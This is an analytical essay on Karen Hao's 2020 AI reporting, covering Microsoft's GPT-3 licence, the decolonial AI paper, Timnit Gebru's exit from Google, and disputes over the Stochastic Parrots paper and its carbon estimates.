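According to the article's subheading, OpenAI was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world", but the article itself is more measured. Hao argued that the most advanced AI needed so much computing power that only the wealthiest companies could pay for it, which gave them influence over both the research and the algorithms that shape people's lives. Some experts wanted the government to fund academic laboratories as a counterweight. OpenAI had seemed to offer an alternative that relied on neither corporate nor public money, but in Hao's view the licence ended that possibility. She noted that part of Microsoft's 2019 investment was in credits for its own cloud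 service, and that in the following months Altman began to stress the need for commercial products in internal messages.

The two companies described the deal differently. OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, without calling the licence exclusive, and promised that the deal would not affect API users. Microsoft (2020) called it exclusive, and in the same post said that it "democratizes AI technology" and that the platform should be available to everyone, including hobbyists. Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft* pointed out that the API was then a limited test that people had to apply to join. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

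"Simply" was too strong, because developers outside Microsoft benefited from GPT-3 and continued to do so. "Democratizes" was also too strong, because a startup that rents a model can use it but can't inspect it, run it on its own machines, or keep it if the owner raises the price. Microsoft could inspect GPT-3 and run it on its own machines, while a university that wanted to study the model for bias could do neither. The licence spread use of the model fairly widely but gave control of it to OpenAI and Microsoft.

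Microsoft soon used its rights. In 2021 it put GPT-3 into Power Apps, where people with no programming experience could describe a command in plain language and get a formula. It then sold the model to business customers through its cloud (Microsoft, *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, worked with OpenAI on Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on a descendant of GPT-3.

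Hao predicted that GPT-3 would be only the first model OpenAI licensed to Microsoft in this way, and Microsoft did get rights to its successors. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, so the 2020 licence no longer matters much in itself. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 but lost the right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power.

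### Decolonial AI

In July 2020, Hao wrote about researchers who traced inequalities in AI back to the European empires. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) started from coloniality, the patterns of power that survive after a colony becomes independent. They looked in the AI industry for the features of colonial rule, in which empires took land, exploited labour and nature, and controlled how people lived. They borrowed the terms "metropole", for an empire's centre, and "periphery", for the places it ruled, and suggested that technology companies could be described as today's metropoles.

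They sorted the harms into three categories. Algorithmic oppression means that automated systems extend the unjust treatment of one group by another, as when software for detecting hate speech labels the ordinary speech of Black and queer people as toxic. Algorithmic exploitation means that companies take unfair advantage of people, often already marginalised ones. The main example is ghost work, the poorly paid labelling of data that AI systems learn from. They cited a 2019 story by Hao as a source on the use of prisoners for this work. Algorithmic dispossession means that rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. For instance, rich countries wrote most of the early guidelines on AI ethics, while Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little say.

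The categories overlap. Boston Review classes software that labels queer slang toxic as dispossession, because it limits people's expression, while Mohamed and colleagues class it as oppression. The overlap matters little for noticing harms, but it makes the scheme hard to use for counting or comparing them.

One example from Mohamed and colleagues has a problem with dates. They wrote that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, partly because data protection was weaker there, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. Hao repeated this. But the American election for which the firm is best known took place in 2016, so the Kenyan election cannot have been a testing ground for it, though the Nigerian one could have been.

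The authors proposed three tactics. Researchers should adopt a "critical technical practice", questioning the assumptions and power relations behind a system while they build it. They should also practise "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. The authors' example was software that scores comments for toxicity, whose developers improved later versions after the people affected exposed its faults. Finally, the authors wanted political communities strong enough to shape, challenge or reverse the use of AI, and named groups such as Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African researchers.

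Hao's article, *The problems AI has today go back centuries* (2020), made this dense paper readable. She began with the 2015 student protests at the University of Cape Town against a statue of the colonialist Cecil Rhodes. The protests had led Mohamed, a South African researcher at DeepMind, to ask what colonial legacies his own field carried. She dropped the three categories and used the five areas where the authors had found them: discrimination, ghost work, testing on vulnerable people, the governance of AI, and development aid. She also renamed the tactics, calling the third simply "solidarity".

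Her version was also more certain than theirs. Mohamed and colleagues called ghost work "a complicated scenario", because it brings flexible jobs and economic development as well as low pay, but Hao wrote that it "neatly extends" the economic relationship between coloniser and colonised. Mohamed and colleagues warned that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to crude opposites, and that scholars should be wary of speaking for the oppressed. Hao left these warnings out and quoted no critic.

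RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021) reports that the paper ranked 87th on Altmetric's list of the most discussed research and commentary of 2020. Altmetric measures attention, which can include shares by people who disagree with a paper.

### What the comparison explains

Critics of the colonial comparison mostly accept that empire still shapes the present, but question whether the word "colonial" explains anything about AI. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* warns that talk of empire can turn into polemic, especially when it rests on a simplistic picture of the past. Historians of empire know that many empires were not as centralised or all-powerful as the word suggests. Halpern agrees that colonial history and data collection are connected, but wants scholars to trace that connection through particular colonies and archives instead of drawing broad analogies between old empires and new platforms.

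Ghost work is a good test because Hao made a causal claim about it. She observed that the Philippines, Kenya and India, all former American or British colonies, had become centres of data work for American and British companies. She attributed this to their cheap, English-speaking workforces, which she said colonial history had created. That is plausible for these three countries, but companies have also found people to label data in prisons and in Venezuela, a former Spanish colony where an economic collapse made workers desperate. All these places have cheap labour, and companies looking for low wages will go wherever they find them. Colonial history helps explain why labour is cheap in some of these places and why the workers there speak English.

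The work also has some value to the people who do it. The University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) reports the scholar De Vries's view that data work in Kenya is neither pure exploitation nor pure benevolence, since it brings income where people have few alternatives. She also wants the workers to have proper protection, psychological support and stable employment, which one can demand without deciding whether the industry is colonial.

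A medical example in the paper supports the same conclusion. American health systems chose patients for extra care using software that predicted their needs from past spending on them. It turned down Black patients more often than white ones. An engineer can correct much of this without a theory of empire, by predicting illness instead of spending. History is more useful for explaining why spending was such a misleading measure for Black patients, and it might have prompted someone to check before the hospitals bought the software. This fits the paper's aim of using history for foresight. The paper offered the theory as one lens among several, and the theory is more convincing that way than as Hao's "one unifying thesis".

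Hao returned to the subject in 2022 with an MIT Technology Review series on AI colonialism. In its opening essay, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, she recalled travelling through Spain while reading *The Costs of Connection*, a book by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias about "data colonialism", and realising that she was in the cities from which Spain had built its empire. Mohamed and colleagues had drawn on the same book, and the essay links to her 2020 article about them. That article introduced her to the argument, but by her own account the book and the journey also shaped the series.

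The essay addressed the most obvious objection, that colonisers enslaved and killed people and AI companies do not. Hao conceded that saying the AI industry was repeating this violence would diminish past traumas. She claimed instead that the industry enriched the powerful at the expense of the poor by "other, more insidious means". This claim is easier to defend, but it also describes much of ordinary capitalism, so the word "colonial" has to be justified case by case.

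The rest of the series tried to do that with reporting from South Africa, Venezuela, Indonesia and New Zealand, which was closer to what Halpern asks for than anything in the 2020 article. Hao continued this theme in an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the 2026 AI summit in India. She argued that calling poorer countries "data rich" reinforces colonial dynamics because it invites outsiders to extract the data. The New Zealand story showed an alternative. A Māori broadcaster had built its own speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings its community volunteered, and it refused to give the recordings to outside companies.

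## Timnit Gebru's exit from Google and the independence of corporate research

Hao's two December stories are about people who studied AI's harms while working for a company that profits from AI. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on Black women than on white men, and had co-founded the group Black in AI. On December 2, 2020, she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

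### Resigned or dismissed

Gebru and Google agree on the main events. That autumn, Gebru, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models and submitted it to a conference. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by November 27.

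In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the Wired reporter Simonite (2021) describes what followed, partly from Gebru's memory and notes. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to her without giving her a copy. Gebru replied with six pages titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", because she did not know who had made the objections. Kacholia responded by asking for confirmation that the paper had been withdrawn or the names removed.

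Gebru then sent two emails on December 1. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said she would leave after having time to prepare her team. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces this email, in which she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results, and suggested looking for pressure from outside the company.

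The next day Kacholia refused the conditions and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She gave the second email as the reason, calling parts of it inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company accepted Gebru's "decision to resign", but Gebru says Google fired her.

"Dismissed" describes what happened to Gebru on December 2 better than "resigned", even if she might have left soon anyway. She had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, which it was free to do, but she proposed to leave at a later date, still to be agreed. Google chose the date itself, cut off her email account and accused her of misconduct, which an employer has no need to do when it accepts a resignation.

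By writing "forced out", Hao took Gebru's side on this point. She attributed the phrase to Gebru's tweets in the first story's opening sentence, but used it as fact in the headline and again in the second story. The headline also gives the paper as the cause, which is more doubtful. In a tweet quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru said Dean had fired her "for my email to Brain women and Allies", and she later told Hao that she did not think the outcome was only about the paper.

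### The paper and its four risks

On December 4, Hao published *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* in MIT Technology Review. Bender, one of the paper's authors, had given the magazine a draft but asked it not to publish the document, because the authors did not want such an early version to circulate. She also withheld her co-authors' names in case Google punished them. Hao described and quoted the draft, but her readers could not check her account against it. Other publications relied on that account, including The New Republic, which used Hao's description while noting that a purported copy of the paper was already online.

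Hao organised her summary of the paper around four risks. The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), shows that the summary was largely accurate, though she counted six authors and there were seven.

The first is environmental harm and financial cost. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity and money, so rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hurts poor communities first.

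The second risk comes from collecting more text than anyone can examine. A model trained on the web learns from racist and sexist writing, and it learns little from people who are seldom online. The published paper notes that OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men, and that surveys found at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, and so lost pages by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document, which would have ruled out datasets on the scale of GPT-3's.

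The third risk is misdirected research. Companies can make money from models that handle language more accurately, so researchers put less work into systems that might understand language or that do well with small, carefully chosen datasets.

Finally, people may mistake fluent machine-generated text for the words of someone who means them. Hao's examples included the student's GPT-3 blog and a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

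Google's researchers later offered evidence against the idea that large models mainly serve the rich. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) described a Google model that translated 100 languages into English. It improved translation for all of them, with the largest gains for languages that have little text online, such as Yoruba. These gains help people who, according to the Stochastic Parrots paper, were likely to miss out, but they don't show that those people benefit as much as English speakers do.

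### The carbon figures

Hao gave two figures for the carbon emissions from training language models, both from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Training a model with a "neural architecture search" would have produced the equivalent of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. Training Google's BERT model, which helps run the company's search engine, produced 1,438 pounds.

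The first number is 435 times the second, but it is for an architecture search, which tries many neural network designs to find a better one, while the BERT figure is for training one model once. Google's search tested 15,000 candidate models and found a design called the Evolved Transformer, which other developers could then use without repeating the search. Patterson and colleagues compared the search to simulating an LED bulb on a supercomputer to improve its design, and training to making a bulb.

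Hao's wording blurred this distinction. She called the larger figure the result of "training one language model" with a search, and told readers to treat both numbers as minimums, "the cost of training a model one time through". That description is right for BERT but wrong for the search, which already included thousands of partly trained models. In a note dated December 7 at the end of the story, the magazine says it added details to clarify the environmental impact, but it doesn't specify which ones. The story still includes the sentence about minimums.

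The larger estimate was also much too high. Strubell and her co-authors had assumed that Google tested every candidate at full size on eight chips. Google had used a smaller model, which cut the computation per training step by a factor of 2.3, and an eighth as much text per step, which cut it by a further factor of eight. Patterson and colleagues found that correcting these two assumptions reduced the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 33,544 pounds, or about 23 times the BERT figure. When they also allowed for Google's own chips and data centre, the estimate fell to 7,096 pounds, 88 times less than the original.

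Hao could not have known this in December 2020, because Patterson and colleagues published the correction in April 2021. Dean co-wrote it with the people who had run the search, who admitted that they had scattered the necessary details across their own paper. Bender and colleagues repeated the old estimate in the version they published in March 2021.

The correction does not make the paper's warning wrong. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 produced 552 metric tons, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the search and about three times the emissions of a passenger jet on a round trip between San Francisco and New York. A correct figure for GPT-3 would have served Hao better than the wrong one for the search. But even 552 tons is small for a large company, and the argument over the search was about a small part of the total, because most of the energy goes into running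 models after training. Patterson and colleagues cited an estimate by Nvidia that running models accounts for 80 to 90% of the work, and Bender and colleagues also noted that it might cost more than training in the long run.

Strubell later objected that Dean and David Patterson, both far senior to her, kept bringing up her old estimate to protect their own or Google's reputation when they could have discussed newer estimates and much larger models.

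### Google's objections to the paper

Fortune (2020) reported that Google declined to comment on the departure and referred reporters to Dean's email. One of Dean's two main complaints was that the paper ignored relevant research, including newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. The other was that the authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for a review.

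Hao, who had read the draft, reported that it had 128 references. She wrote that it mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but that the authors considered these efforts insufficient. Bender said she was open to adding other works. Gebru told Hao that the authors had sent the draft to many of the researchers they cited, including builders of large models and people likely to disagree, and had collected comments but not yet worked through them. So the draft was unfinished, as Dean implied, but the authors were already revising it. The published paper has 158 references, and the conference's reviewers accepted it. Authors routinely add missing citations, and a company does not normally order them to withdraw a paper because some are missing.

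Dean's complaint about the deadline is stronger. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing. Dean knew of it in October and told her he would learn from reading it. But knowing about the project did not give reviewers a draft to read, and a Google executive who asked for a copy never got one. However, Dean acknowledges in his email that someone at Google approved the paper for submission. If the approval came too early, the person who gave it was at least partly responsible.

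Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, questioned whether the review was normal. He wrote that Google had always checked his papers for sensitive information, but "never for the quality of the literature review".

The objections that Bengio read to Gebru were different from Dean's. According to her notes, the anonymous reviewers thought the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of the models to avoid the problems. If her notes are accurate, the reviewers were worried about both the paper's scholarship and how it made Google's products look.

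Simonite found that the paper did not attack Google, so it is hard to see what alarmed the company. The paper reported no new experiments, and it discussed OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as Google's BERT, which it mentioned more than a dozen times. An academic who had read it called it "middle of the road". That makes the order to retract it harder to defend, but it also makes it less likely that Gebru lost her job over the paper alone. She had argued with managers for two years about the treatment of women and Black employees, and Google told Simonite that managers withheld details of the review partly because they feared she would spread them inside the company. Some employees suspected a rivalry with other teams working on responsible AI. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why.

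### Whether the models understand language

Hao also wrote that most AI researchers admitted these models had no real understanding of language and were "merely excellent at manipulating it". She cited no survey of researchers. Bender and colleagues argued that a model has no access to meaning, because language joins form to meaning and the training text contains only the form. They pointed to experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and found that models had relied on those clues. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", which haphazardly stitches together pieces of language according to probability.

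That description no longer fits the best models. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result settled a question from the 1970s about which calculations are inherently hard. Nobody had proved it before, so the models could not have copied the proof from their training text. A month earlier, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it produced hundreds of papers.

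A defender of the parrot argument can reply that mathematics is the easiest case for a machine that handles only form, since software can check proofs without understanding them. But the model first has to interpret the problem, choose a method and notice when it fails, which we would call understanding in a student. The argument's premise has also changed, because leading models now learn from images and from feedback on whether their answers are correct, as well as from text.

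But Bender and colleagues meant something more by "understanding." They wrote that people use language to convey intentions to listeners whose minds they try to imagine, and no theorem can show that a model does this.

The proofs most weaken the case for the third risk, because the research that the paper called misdirected has produced results. They do not reduce the fourth risk, because fluent text that nobody vouches for can still mislead readers, and a more capable model will write more convincing text.

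### The interview and the protest

Hao interviewed Gebru by video on December 14, and MIT Technology Review published an edited version. Gebru described two years of "constant fighting" at Google and said she had cried when Kacholia told her to retract the paper. She said that public relations and policy staff had watered down her team's results before, and that she had expected them to ask for changes this time too.

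The interview is valuable as Gebru's own account, but Hao did not challenge it much. In the published version, she asked whether Gebru saw herself as a martyr but did not ask about the one-day notice or Gebru's offer to leave, the two points on which Google based its case. Google declined to comment on the interview.

Gebru wanted researchers to have more choices than military funding or a corporate salary, and governments to oversee technology companies. She said universities and conferences should reconsider how much money they take from these companies. She did not conclude that companies should stop doing research on AI ethics, but she argued that critics inside a company need labour and whistleblower protection. Without it, she said, they risk becoming a "fig leaf", a phrase she took from Mitchell.

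A petition called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship." Hao reported that more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other supporters had signed it by the time of her first story, and over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others by December 15. Few of the signers can have known exactly what happened, so their number is not evidence about who was right. But the employees publicly accused their own employer, which suggests that many of them thought the same thing could happen to them. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some outside researchers were refusing to review Google's papers.

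### Whether companies can host their critics

Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. She had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination, and Google accused her of taking confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google fired her for raising concerns about race and gender. "Stochastic Parrots" came out in March, with a note that an employer had required some of the paper's seven authors to remove their names. It lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

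Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity" and announced that Google would count progress on diversity in top executives' performance reviews. But he also promised firmer guidance on research priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this meant more involvement by lawyers and product teams in papers on sensitive or commercial subjects. Gebru had asked for a more transparent review, but this change gave more say to the people whose products a critical paper might hurt.

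Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained in an internal email that lawyers had changed a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. His complaint is stronger evidence of interference than Gebru's case because it involves no dispute over resignation or conduct.

Still, companies have sometimes tolerated criticism. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini showed that face analysis software from Microsoft and IBM failed on Black women. A product manager asked her some questions, and Microsoft's research division then promoted the press coverage on its homepage. Her team at Google helped persuade the company to offer only a limited face recognition service, even though this lost it some sales. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research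 started getting to search and ads". If so, a company that is a good place to study harms in a minor product can still be a bad place to study them in its main source of revenue.

WIRED's *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) blamed the industry's control over the field's funding. Independent funding would help, but outside researchers also need access to companies' information. Strubell and her co-authors could publish their carbon estimate without Google's permission, but they overestimated the search's emissions by a factor of 88 because they lacked facts that Google had. Google's own researchers had those facts but needed the company's approval to publish.

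A similar conflict arose in October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI's accusation resembles the one Google made against Mitchell, and outsiders again cannot easily judge it because the company holds most of the evidence.

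In April 2021 some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that researchers at companies disclose who had vetted their work and how, and that corporate labs set up ways to report wrongdoing. This remedy was smaller than Gebru's and would not require a new law or a new source of money. Under the disclosure rule, Carlini's readers would have learned that lawyers had edited his paper.
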